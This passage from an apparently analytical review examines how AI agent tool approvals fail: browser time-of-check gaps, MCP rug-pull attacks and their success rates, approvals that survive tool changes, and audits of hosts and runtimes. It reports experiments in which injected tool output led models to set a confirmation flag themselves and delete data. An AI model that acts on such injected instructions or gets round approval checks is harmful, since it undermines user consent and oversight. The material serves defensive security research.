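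Their agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and they tried three defences. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second monitored for risky pairs of calls. It caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 percent in the agent's own plans. It assessed tools only by their descriptions and did not take the task into account.

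The third defence combined two calls into one operation. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer reasoned between the calls. However, this also means the model can't evaluate the first call's result before the second call runs.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained the flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which is too small to establish much. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain why 55 plans were vulnerable when only 12 percent of the executed runs were. Their firmer result is that the gap became about 95 percent shorter. But they only counted opportunities for an attack, and no attacker in the study tried to use one.

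Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, did exploit the gap, with agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent looks at a page, typically thinks for 5 to 15 seconds and then clicks, while the page goes on changing. Let s₁ be the page when the agent looked, s₂ the page when it acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to on page s. The action goes wrong when

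Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

For example, a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks "buy". The click is the same as planned, so a fingerprint of "click at this position" would still match. An approval for a browser agent would have to cover both the button and the price shown beside it.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Every agent failed in all nine cases where a value changed or a time limit ran out. In the other five cases, something new appeared or moved on the page, such as a subscription box covering the intended link. The seven agents that click at screen coordinates also failed all five, but the three that identify a button by its place in the page's code passed them, because covering a button does not change its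 place in the code.

The failures differ in seriousness. Buying at the wrong price loses money, while an agent that enters an expired login code only has to try again. Jiang and colleagues scored whether a mismatch occurred and did not measure the harm that followed.

One of the agents was then tested with a monitor that records changes to the page while the model computes its next action and cancels the action if it finds any. All 14 cases led to a failure without the monitor, but none did with it in ten attempts at each. A written warning to be careful about page updates made no difference. The monitor reduces the time in which a page change can go undetected from roughly 10 seconds to about 0.13, and adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

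A monitor that cancels an action after any relevant change will naturally stop attacks that consist of such changes. It also causes unnecessary interruptions, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can trigger one. They suggest that browsers let an agent submit an action together with a fingerprint of its target, and carry out the action only if the fingerprint still matches. That would apply the matching rule for approvals to web pages and close the remaining gap.

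### Rug pulls against working products

The page in the browser study changed within seconds, but a rug pull can come months after approval. Few tests include rug pulls. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares three sets of attack tests for MCP and marks only MCPSecBench as covering changes made after approval.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes that test. The server behaves well during the first interactions, then tries to extract sensitive data. The February 2026 version of the study reports that, in 15 runs on each platform, the attack succeeded 93.3 percent of the time on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, 73.3 percent on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and 93.3 percent on the code editor Cursor, version 2.3.29. The researchers repeated the attack with two added defences. MCIP-Guardian has a second model judge each call, and Firewalled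 Agentic Networks (FAN) relies mainly on fixed rules.

| Host | Successful rug pulls, no added defence | With MCIP-Guardian | With FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Cursor 2.3.29, default settings | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Both defences stopped the attack on Claude Desktop, but neither did so reliably elsewhere. The small increases in the table could easily be due to chance. Even the zero for FAN on Claude Desktop may overstate the protection, because the system refused the attack in only nine of the 15 runs. By the researchers' definitions, the other six failed for unrelated technical reasons.

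The study can't show whether a new approval prompt would have helped, because the test program handled the hosts' permission prompts and no user could notice anything. Neither added defense compares a tool with its approved version. The description of the attack also doesn't specify whether the tool's definition changed, which a fingerprint would catch, or only its behavior.

The wording of the test may also have affected the results. In one published example, the user asked for the weather forecast for README.md, whether or not that was a real city. Claude refused because README.md is a file name. It might have been less likely to refuse an ordinary request.

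*MCPShield* (2026), from the same month, describes a rug pull more precisely. Its test server lists harmless weather tools, but at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call it starts running malicious code when those tools are called. As in the update to `postmark-mcp`, the tool definitions stay the same.

*ProbeID* (October 2026) tests a defence suited to that case. The defence sends each tool fixed test inputs, measures how much the answers normally vary, and later checks whether new answers fall outside that range. It accepted 55 of 59 tools for monitoring and reduced the number of corrupted calls across 16 benchmark tasks. It can detect only changes that show up in a tool's answers, so it would probably have missed the hidden copies that `postmark-mcp` sent.

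Newer models have replaced those tested in MCPSecBench, and few tests of rug pulls use current models. The closest test is jkelly-dev1's small experiment with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Ameur and colleagues tested software instead of models, and found that MCP's official Python and TypeScript software development kits still sent a call after a server had widened the approved tool.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (September 2026) tested malicious updates to hooks, the small programs that a host runs at set moments, in Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Purpose-built hooks achieved the attacker's aim for 92 percent of 50 targets. The rate was 56 percent when hooks delivered malicious tool descriptions from an older benchmark. In that version, the hooks ran in only 38 of the 50 cases, and the model still had to decide to call the harmful tool. The difference suggests that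 an attacker who can replace code the host runs automatically has less need to persuade the model.

### From success in a test to attacks in practice

Each of these experiments creates the dangerous condition and measures what happens next. The number of harmful events in real use also depends on how often the condition arises:

expected harmful events = n × q × s

where n is the number of approved actions, q the share in which something goes wrong or an attacker intervenes, and s the share of those that end in harm. The experiments set q to 1 and estimate s, or some step toward it.

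A firm can measure q itself for accidents. Suppose that its bank's acknowledgement gets lost once in 10,000 transfers (an invented figure). If agents ask again 58 percent of the time, and the system issues a new token each time, about one transfer in 17,000 will happen twice. A firm making 100 transfers a day would see a duplicate roughly every six months, often enough to justify a ledger.

Nobody has a comparable figure for rug pulls, and one can't be calculated from the reported cases. The 93.3 percent figure for Claude Desktop applies to a user who has already connected a malicious server and approves every prompt.

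Test results can shift when the attacker changes. Rashidi points out that researchers usually test defences against attacks they wrote themselves. The review contrasts this with a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which between 69.0 and 98.6 percent could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. Kodathala and colleagues accept that an attacker who tried every technique against each design, instead of one scripted technique per scenario, would do better against the weaker designs and might get past ASU.

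This problem affects the claims about mechanisms less. An approval that doesn't identify a call can be used for another call, and a system that stores only tokens can issue a second token, regardless of who the attacker is or how rarely it happens. None of these experiments had the records from hosts in normal use that are needed to estimate how often it happens, such as counts of repeated requests, refused replays and definitions that no longer match their fingerprints.

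## Audits of what agent software ties an approval to

Records of how people approve tool use in everyday work are scarce, but researchers can inspect the software that grants and stores approvals. Audits published in 2026 cover dozens of hosts and developer kits. Some findings come from running the software and others from reading its code or documentation. Documentation is the weakest evidence, because a product may not behave as its maker describes.

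### What MCP requires when a tool changes

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves approval almost entirely to the host application. The specification's page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it requires neither.

A server may change its tools over time. If it has advertised that it sends notices of these changes, it should notify any client that has subscribed to them. The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list of tools again. The page doesn't require the client to compare the new definitions with the old ones, or to ask the user for approval again if they differ.

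The revision does forbid a server from varying its tool list between connections or as a side effect of a client's other requests. The Deadbugz server, which replaced its tool definitions after a client's third call, appears to break this rule. An attacker can ignore the rule, but it gives a host good reason to treat such a change as suspicious.

Clients may also work from an outdated tool list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the reuse period that a server attaches to its list is only a hint, and the tools may change before it ends. A change notice cancels the stored copy immediately. If the server marks the list as public, a shared gateway may keep a copy and give it to every user. Each client counts the period from when it receives the list, so with a five-minute period, a client that receives a four-minute-old copy could use it until it is nine minutes old, unless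 the gateway shortens the period.

The revision also narrows one gap in pinning, the use of schema documents stored elsewhere on the web. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers state in a blog post about the release candidate that software must not fetch such documents automatically.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still has no rule that ties an approval to a tool's definition. The list of changes in its July revision includes no fingerprints, signed definitions or renewed approvals. MCP's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 2026, has no titles on these subjects. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that intercepts and checks MCP traffic, describes SEP-1766, a proposal to pin tools by their digests. The proposal was still open on 1 May and is not in the index. In March, MCP's maintainers listed five open proposals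 for annotations and related features, including a `trustedHint`, none of which is in the index.

The maintainers have written a comparable rule for login credentials. Since July, a client must store its credentials under the identity of the authorization server that issued them, and must register again if that server changes. A similar rule could require a client to store each approval under the tool's fingerprint, and to ask for approval again if the fingerprint changes.

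### Whether the host asks at all

Approval is left to the hosts, and many don't prompt the user for it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. Seven applications prompt the user for approval before ordinary MCP calls by default: Visual Studio Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI. Thirty-two hosts have no approval step in a default setup, including all 16 SDKs and 16 applications, among them Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. The other two are Qwen Code, in which a language model judges each call, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which decides based on the tool's annotations.

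These results come mainly from reading code. An AI coding agent traced a call's path through each host's source, and a second agent from another vendor reached the same result for all 20 hosts it checked. The researchers also ran seven hosts with a test server that could delete notes. Five deleted a note without an approval prompt, while Crush and Codex CLI showed one, as expected from the code.

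The missing approval prompt is less worrying in an SDK than in a finished application, because the developer can add one. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer either an approval option or a hook that runs before each call. However, a developer who assumes that the SDK includes a prompt by default will ship an agent that runs tool calls without approval.

Two of the hosts that do ask for approval can also stop asking after a server changes its annotations. Visual Studio Code doesn't ask about tools marked read-only. Codex CLI doesn't ask about tools marked as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system.

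A server can also use elicitation to ask the user a question through the host, but few servers do. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95). Some server developers expect the host to handle confirmation. For that reason, a server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default.

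In a sample of 1,000 code repositories, the researchers found 168 server tools that request confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the request, 130 of them can still run, because 30 proceed without confirmation and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

A flag like this is a poor substitute for approval because the model can set it itself. The researchers connected five low-cost models to the test server through four SDKs without approval steps and hid an instruction to delete an extra note in a tool's output. On a server that required `confirm=true`, models tried to delete that note in 169 of the runs where the hidden text didn't mention the flag. In 127 of those 169 runs, they set the flag themselves and deleted the note. Across all versions of the test, models deleted the extra note in 479 of 1,200 runs. The results ranged from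 0 of 240 runs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, nothing enforced human approval by default. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5 percent, about what it would be if all seven enforce approval by default. The researchers assessed those seven only from documentation. The percentages count pairs, not actual calls, so a popular application has no more weight than an obscure one.

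Changing the hosts' defaults would eliminate most of the unapproved share. It would fall to 5.4 percent if every host asked for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it read-only or non-destructive. The rest would be destructive tools that their servers had labeled as safe. Users would also see more prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software wrongly classified as destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent.

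### Whether the approved call is the one that runs

An approval prompt protects the user only if the software then runs the call that the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues checked this in ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's steps and can pause it for approval. They ran nine with a scripted stand-in for the model and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether an approval fixed the call's arguments.

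For each mechanism, the researchers tried to change the arguments after approval through the documented function for resuming a paused run and, separately, by editing the runtime's saved data. They also restored an earlier saved state to see whether the same approval would work again.

| Mechanism and version | Could different arguments run after approval? | Could one approval run twice after a rollback? |
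|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | No | Yes |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval of code | No | No |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0, elicitation | No | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Only by editing the saved session | Yes |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, hook before each call | Yes, through a later hook | No |

Three mechanisms bound the approval to the action, one partly did, and four did not. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed because it ties each call's identifier to one canonical version of the arguments. If the user approves 20 dollars for Northgate and someone resumes the run with 2,000 dollars under the same identifier, the SDK rejects the call. AutoGen runs exactly the code that the user approved, and the MCP kit keeps the arguments on the server while the user answers.

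LangGraph and Agno read the arguments from the saved state when the run resumes, so a plain "approve" runs the tool with whatever arguments are saved at that moment. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history supplied by the program that resumes the run, so that program can substitute different ones. In CrewAI, one hook can approve a call and a later hook can alter it, which Kodathala and colleagues rate as a minor gap.

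An attacker needs some access to exploit these failures. In LangGraph, for example, they must be able to resume the firm's paused runs. That may be easy inside a company where several services share the same runtime, but hard for an outsider. In either case, the user who approved the payment would have no way to notice the change.

Elicitation in the MCP kit passed this test by keeping the arguments fixed, but it doesn't ensure that the user sees them. The server writes the question, and the kit forwards it unchanged. Kodathala and colleagues set up two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another, that produced identical questions. Both payments ran after the user accepted.

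The rollback problem affected five mechanisms, including the otherwise strong OpenAI Agents SDK. These runtimes save a paused run so that it can continue later, perhaps on another machine. A runtime might save its state just after the firm approves the payment, and then pay Northgate. If an operator restores that save after a crash and resumes the run, the runtime pays Northgate again. The approval has no nonce or expiry, and restoring the save erases the record that the run had used it. A record of used approvals kept outside the saved state would survive the rollback and prevent the second payment.

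Upgrading doesn't necessarily remove these flaws. An earlier report found that Agno let arguments change after approval in versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and arguments could still be changed after approval on all three. A developer who moved to 3.0.10 because it was outside the published range would still be exposed. Version 3.1.3 did stop a repeat of the same approved call, which ran twice on the two older versions.

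The researchers also found no limit on the number of pending approvals in any of the seven mechanisms where they could measure it. In five runtimes, a single model turn raised 20 approval requests. They concluded from reading the programming interfaces that no runtime produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify, but they did not test this and left such judgments out of their counts.

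The tests cover each runtime's documented approval feature, not any protections a team might add around it. They also cover only changed arguments and repeated calls. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, could run exactly the arguments the user approved and still send them to a tool whose definition had changed.

### Whether an approval survives a change to the tool

Ameur and colleagues, who proposed SchemaCaps, surveyed how eight clients and scanners handled changes to a tool after approval, as of 30 September 2026. For the products they could run, they built a server with a file-reading tool. During a session, the server removed the tool's restriction to a safe folder and added an argument for a web address, but kept the tool's name and description the same. After the server notified the client of the change, the client fetched the new tool list and made a call that only the wider schema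 would accept.

| Product and version | Evidence | What happens when the schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK 1.31.0 | Test and code | Sends the wider call |
| MCP Python SDK 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Test and code | Sends the wider call |
| Vercel AI SDK 7.0.123 | Test and code | Accepts it silently, unless the developer turns on a check that reports any change |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Test and code | Gives no warning |
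| Visual Studio Code 1.139.1 | Code | Keeps the approval |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Documentation | Loads the new definition; its rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Not determined |
| Cursor 3.22 | Documentation | Not determined |

None of the six products whose behavior could be determined asks for approval again after a tool changes. For an SDK, which has no user to ask, this mostly means that the developer has to write the code that compares the tool with the approved version. Users of a finished application such as Visual Studio Code can't add that check. Visual Studio Code's source code derives a tool's identifier from the tool's name, so a saved approval continues to apply to whatever the server now offers under that name.

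The evidence for Claude Code is weaker, because Ameur and colleagues relied on its documentation. If the documentation is accurate, a rule that allows `send_payment` still matches after the payment service adds an argument. The user can limit the rule to one project, but this doesn't restrict what the tool can do there.

Cursor requires approval for MCP calls by default, but users can keep a list of tools that may run without it. Its documentation doesn't explain what happens to a listed tool when its definition changes. The fix for MCPoison covers the command that starts a server but not the tool definitions that the running server sends, so it doesn't answer this question.

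Closed products are the hardest to assess. Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual tests for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them. None of these audits covers ChatGPT. A firm that uses one of these products can test it by connecting a harmless server, approving a tool, changing the tool's definition and checking whether a new approval prompt appears.

### How much "always allow" lets through

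A saved approval can also become too broad while the tool stays the same, because the agent starts using the tool for other things. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 50 work sessions in which six developers at two companies used Visual Studio Code's Copilot with MCP tools. The researchers replayed the 1,435 tool calls from these sessions to see which ones each approval method would have stopped.

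They looked for boundary crossings, meaning calls that go beyond what the user has already approved. To identify one, they describe each call by four properties:

φ = (i, o, τ, E)

Here i is where the data comes from, o is where it goes, τ marks whether it is sensitive, and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. A call φ stays within an approved boundary φ′ only if

i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

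where ⊑ means "is no broader than". For example, a user lets an agent search the folder `/project/sales/`. A search of a file in that folder is within the boundary. A search of the whole home directory crosses it because the source is broader, and deleting a file in the sales folder crosses it because the user approved only reading.

By this definition, the sessions contained 291 crossings, about a fifth of all calls. In one, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project. "Always allow" flagged none of the 291, whether it applied to a single tool or to a whole server. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges each call, stopped only six, because it checks for inherently dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user has approved.

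The replay had to give zero because of what "always allow" means. The count of 291 is more informative, because it shows that ordinary work often goes beyond the first approved use. Such a crossing is not necessarily a mistake, since the developer may have wanted the second project's folder deleted. Li and colleagues did not count how many crossings caused harm.

Their own system, ConLeash, caught 278 of the crossings, or 95.5 percent. It sits between the host and the server, lets calls within an approved boundary through, and prompts the user about the rest. Each prompt offers several scopes, such as one file or the folder that contains it, and the user's choice becomes the new boundary. Users can also set absolute rules, such as never sending files outside the project to external recipients.

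The researchers labeled the crossings with the same definition that ConLeash enforces, so the 95.5 percent figure measures how well the program applies its own rules. An independent judge of what the developers meant to allow might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. For the real sessions, the researchers compared only the share of crossings caught, not the number of needless prompts. On 984 scripted sessions generated by a language model, ConLeash let 98.3 percent of permitted calls through without asking.

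One part of the definition looks unsafe because it treats the internal network as narrower than the public internet, so permission to contact public websites also covers services inside the company. Many firms would consider access to an internal database more sensitive than access to a public website.

ConLeash's decisions also depend on a language model, which assigns the four properties before a fixed set of rules compares the boundaries. The comparison takes about 8 milliseconds, but the model takes 4.69 seconds per call unless the system has stored the answer. The model sometimes labels similar calls differently, which causes unnecessary prompts.

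Limited permissions may suit users better than unlimited ones. In one study, 16 participants chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions when ConLeash limited the permission's scope, compared with 13.3 percent when the permission covered the whole tool.

ConLeash doesn't protect against a tool that changes after approval. Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their threat model, and the language model decides what a call does partly from the server's description of the tool. A server that rewrote its description could make a harmful call appear to fall within an approved boundary. A host would also need to pin the tool's definition, so that each label is based on the description the user approved.

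## Measurements of how often tools change

A host that pins tools raises an alert whenever a definition differs from the approved one, whatever the reason. The value of that alert as a sign of attack depends on how often honest developers change their tools. Let m be the number of tools per 1,000 that turn malicious in a month, and b the number that change harmlessly. If the host detects both kinds of change, the share of alerts that come from attacks is

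m / (m + b)

Suppose m is 0.1, meaning that attackers change one tool in 10,000 each month (an invented figure). If one tool in 1,000 also receives a harmless update each month, about one alert in 11 comes from an attack, and users have good reason to study each one. If 50 in 1,000 do, only one alert in 501 comes from an attack, and the other 500 each require a review or interrupt somebody.

The reported cases show that m is above zero, but not by how much. Several 2026 studies measured quantities related to b, but they counted different things.

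### A census of the public registry

The MCP project runs a public registry in which publishers list servers under fixed names. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers. Each entry contains a short description and usually the packages to install, the web address of a hosted service, or both. The registry also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so Kraishan could compare each version with the next, though only 8,900 servers had more than one version.

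Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or web addresses at least once. Kraishan classes 40.6 percent as having changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. "Silently" doesn't imply concealment. Most silent changes were probably rewritten descriptions, since 36.4 percent of the servers had rewritten theirs, and a rewrite can be as small as a corrected spelling.

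The change closest to a rug pull was rarer. In 370 cases, or 4.2 percent, a server kept its name in the registry but moved its web address to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these routine migrations, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover. A move shouldn't affect a client that saved the old address and never looks it up again.

These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with a single version, which had no earlier entry to compare. Across the whole registry, about 21 percent of servers had a change of any kind and 1.7 percent had a new host. Of the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared, which suggests that many publishers were fixing mistakes in a new listing.

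None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. The payment service could rewrite the description of `send_payment` without changing anything in the registry, or reword its registry listing without changing a tool. The census therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many servers changed their tools, and it did not count attacks.

### Whether servers that change are less secure

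Kraishan also ran a scanner for security weaknesses on the source code of 14,353 servers. Among the 6,699 with several versions, servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with the others (95 percent confidence interval, 2.56 to 3.42). For example, if 8 percent of the other servers had such a finding, about 20 percent of the silently changed servers would have one.

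A finding is only a pattern in the code that may indicate a weakness. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, and 56 percent were real. The share ranged from 17 percent for command injection, in which outside text can run as a command, to 93 percent for dependencies without a fixed version. It was 71 percent for the most common high-severity finding, a server that accepts network connections without proper authentication.

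The association is also weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests, because the comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code. Larger programs triggered the scanner more often, and they may well change more often too. Kraishan attributes both frequent changes and weak security to hasty development. If that is right, a silent change is a reason to look at a server's quality, but it is little evidence about the publisher's intentions.

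The scanner found no tool descriptions containing openly malicious instructions. This result bears on m because it means obvious attacks of that kind are probably rare. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched, and it would miss disguised instructions or text that a server fetches later.

### The registry over 89 days

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry through 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The snapshots covered 19,099 servers in total, as the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. For each server, Bharti computed one fingerprint of the whole entry and another of its description, which the registry limits to 100 characters.

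| Time since first look | Entries that had changed | Descriptions that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable, because three separate groups of servers gave 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3 percent. The 89-day figures come mainly from servers that were already in the registry in the spring. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* also notes that the observations ended on the day MCP released its July revision, so they exclude any updates that developers made in response.

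A small group of servers made most of the changes. Among the 18,748 that Bharti observed for long enough, 75.2 percent never changed, while the busiest 5 percent produced 61 percent of all changes. This makes it easy to overestimate how quickly a reviewed list goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.465 percent of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

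1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

which is three times the share that Bharti measured. The calculation fails because many of the changes on later days come from servers that have already changed.

Rechecking only the servers whose descriptions have changed before would catch about a fifth of later changes. These servers are more likely to change again. Of the servers whose description changed in the first half of the study, 13.8 percent had another change in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent of the rest. But only about 5 percent of servers had any earlier change. In a group of 1,000, that is roughly 50 servers, of which 7 would change again, while 27 of the other 950 would also change. Rechecking only the 50 would therefore catch 7 of the 34 changes.

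The actual test gave almost the same result. Rechecking the 5 percent of servers with the most earlier changes caught 19 to 22 percent of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. When new servers were included, it caught only about 9 to 12 percent, because a ranking based on past changes can't include servers that arrived later. New servers also change more often. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

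Bharti recommends comparing fingerprints for every server and reviewing a description again as soon as its fingerprint changes, with a regular check of the whole registry as a backup. At the end of the study, reviewing descriptions when they changed would have meant about 39 reviews a day, compared with about 2,700 a day to review every description weekly. Bharti runs a commercial scanner of MCP servers, but the released data support the comparison without relying on that product.

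Of the scanner's 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to a description that the publisher had replaced. In 379 of these cases, the description was already out of date when the scanner checked it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

### Changes to the tools themselves

To count changes in tools, researchers have to install old releases and request the tool list from each one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for 515 servers from npm, with 9,273 versions and 6,436 different tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the tools in the first version and withdrawn another 22.1 percent, leaving fewer than half unchanged.

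The most common changes were reworded tool descriptions and added tools. The percentages can't be converted into a monthly rate, because the time between a server's first and latest versions varies and the study doesn't report it. The researchers found the 515 servers through catalogs and keyword searches and kept only those that still ran, so the sample isn't random.

In the re-approval counts from Ameur and colleagues, the official MCP servers had 109 changes to existing tools across 337 pairs of releases, or about one for every three pairs. Popular third-party servers had 1,895 changes across 228 pairs, or about eight per pair. This group contained at most 15 servers over 21 months, so the average was at least six changes per server per month, although a few large servers may account for most of the changes.

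A tool's behavior can also change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 public servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers changed by more than their normal variation, although every server kept the same version number. Three were weather tools passing on new data. A fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers were completely different from the originals by day 55. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, apparently because the installer picked a different release of a supporting library, which worded error messages differently. None of the seven changes showed signs of being malicious.

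Hosted servers often stop working. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers on the open internet were unreachable about three days after researchers had first confirmed them. A server may be different when it comes back, although an outage alone doesn't show that a tool has changed. Bharti counted 778 times that a listing vanished from the registry and came back, 43 of them with a different entry.

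### Why there is no single rate of change

| Study | What it counted | Population | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Servers whose registry entry changed | 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Bharti | Servers whose registry entry changed | Servers listed at the start of each period | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools modified or withdrawn | Tools in the first version of 515 npm servers | First to latest version | 32.5% and 22.1% |
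| Ameur and colleagues | Changes to existing tools | At most 15 popular third-party servers | 21 months | 1,895 changes |
| *ProbeID* | Tools whose answers changed | 59 tools at fixed versions | 11 weeks | 7 tools |
| Liu and colleagues | Hosted servers that worked | 1,869 servers on Smithery | 12 weeks | Fell from 72.7% to 52.0% |
| *Exposed by Design* | Servers that became unreachable | 464 internet-facing servers | About 3 days | 41.6% |

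Kraishan's 51.1 percent and Bharti's finding that three-quarters of servers never changed refer to the same registry, and they roughly agree when both are expressed as shares of all servers. Kraishan's figure becomes 21 percent, close to the 25 percent that changed during Bharti's study. The 11.9 percent for seven of 59 tools matches Bharti's 30-day figure only by chance. The first concerns answers over eleven weeks, and the second concerns registry entries over one month.

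The counts from Ameur and colleagues are the most useful for a host that pins definitions, because they compared the same text that the host would. At six changes a month, a popular third-party server produces 72 alerts a year. If one such server in 1,000 turned malicious each year (again an invented figure) and caused one alert, about one alert in 72,000 would come from an attack.

An alert is more informative when it covers a kind of change that honest developers seldom make. In the census, about nine times as many servers rewrote their description as moved to another host. Users who are alerted only to new hosts therefore get fewer alerts and have more reason to read each one. However, an attacker can avoid triggering an alert by making a different kind of change.

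### When an honest update changes what a call does

An update can change how an agent acts even when nobody intends harm. Liu and colleagues instructed a language model to make realistic changes to 123 servers while keeping the original functions working, then measured how well agents completed their tasks. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average score from an automated judge fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. It also scored lower on older releases of real servers than on current ones, so going back to an earlier version can reduce performance too.

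Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found cases in which the difference affects security. They examined the interval between a model writing a call and a server running it. The call may be waiting for approval while the server's operator installs an update, returns to an earlier release or sends the call to another copy of the server. Nothing in an ordinary MCP call ties it to the release the model wrote it for.

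Their main example is GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent create a repository. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a call that gives only the repository's name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public by default and version 1.4 makes it private. A model could read the definition from version 1.4 and leave out the visibility setting, and the user would then approve a private repository. If the operator returned to version 1.3 before the call ran, the same call would create a public one. The researchers confirmed both results using a local recorder in place of GitHub, so they published nothing on GitHub itself.

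In that case the two definitions differ, so a host that checks fingerprints just before execution could detect the change. That check would not detect the change between two releases of the reference MCP server for Git, because they define the relevant tool identically. The November 2025 release treats one crafted argument as an instruction to Git and creates a file, while the December release rejects the call. DBHub, a server for databases, behaved similarly. Version 0.22.2 let a call alter the database in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused the same call.

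The newer release is safer in all three examples. The danger comes from running a call on an older release, either after a rollback or while an operator is still replacing old copies with new ones. A host should therefore require approval for a return to an earlier version, even if the user approved that version before.

Kim and Kang also showed that a real agent runtime can run an outdated call after it is approved. They connected OpenAI's Codex, running a GPT-5.6 model, to a test tool they had made. While a call waited for permission, they changed the tool's default recipient, and the server sent a notice that its tools had changed. Codex kept the original call, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. Comparing fingerprints of the arguments would not have caught the change in any of these calls, because the model had left the arguments empty.

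The three pairs of releases show that this problem exists in widely available software, but not how common it is, because Kim and Kang looked for releases with a known difference.

### Tying a call to the version for which the model wrote it

As a remedy, Kim and Kang propose formation-consistent dispatch. A call may run only on the tool version whose definition the model read, or on one replacement that the host recorded when the model wrote the call.

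1. The host stores the definitions it shows the model, together with signed records that identify the server's code and configuration.
2. When the model writes a call, the host attaches the matching record without changing the arguments. If an approved replacement exists, the host records that too.
3. A gateway sends the call to the original version for as long as it is available.
4. Once the original version has retired and has no unfinished calls, the gateway may use the recorded replacement. If there is none, it refuses the call, and the model has to write a new one, which goes through approval again.
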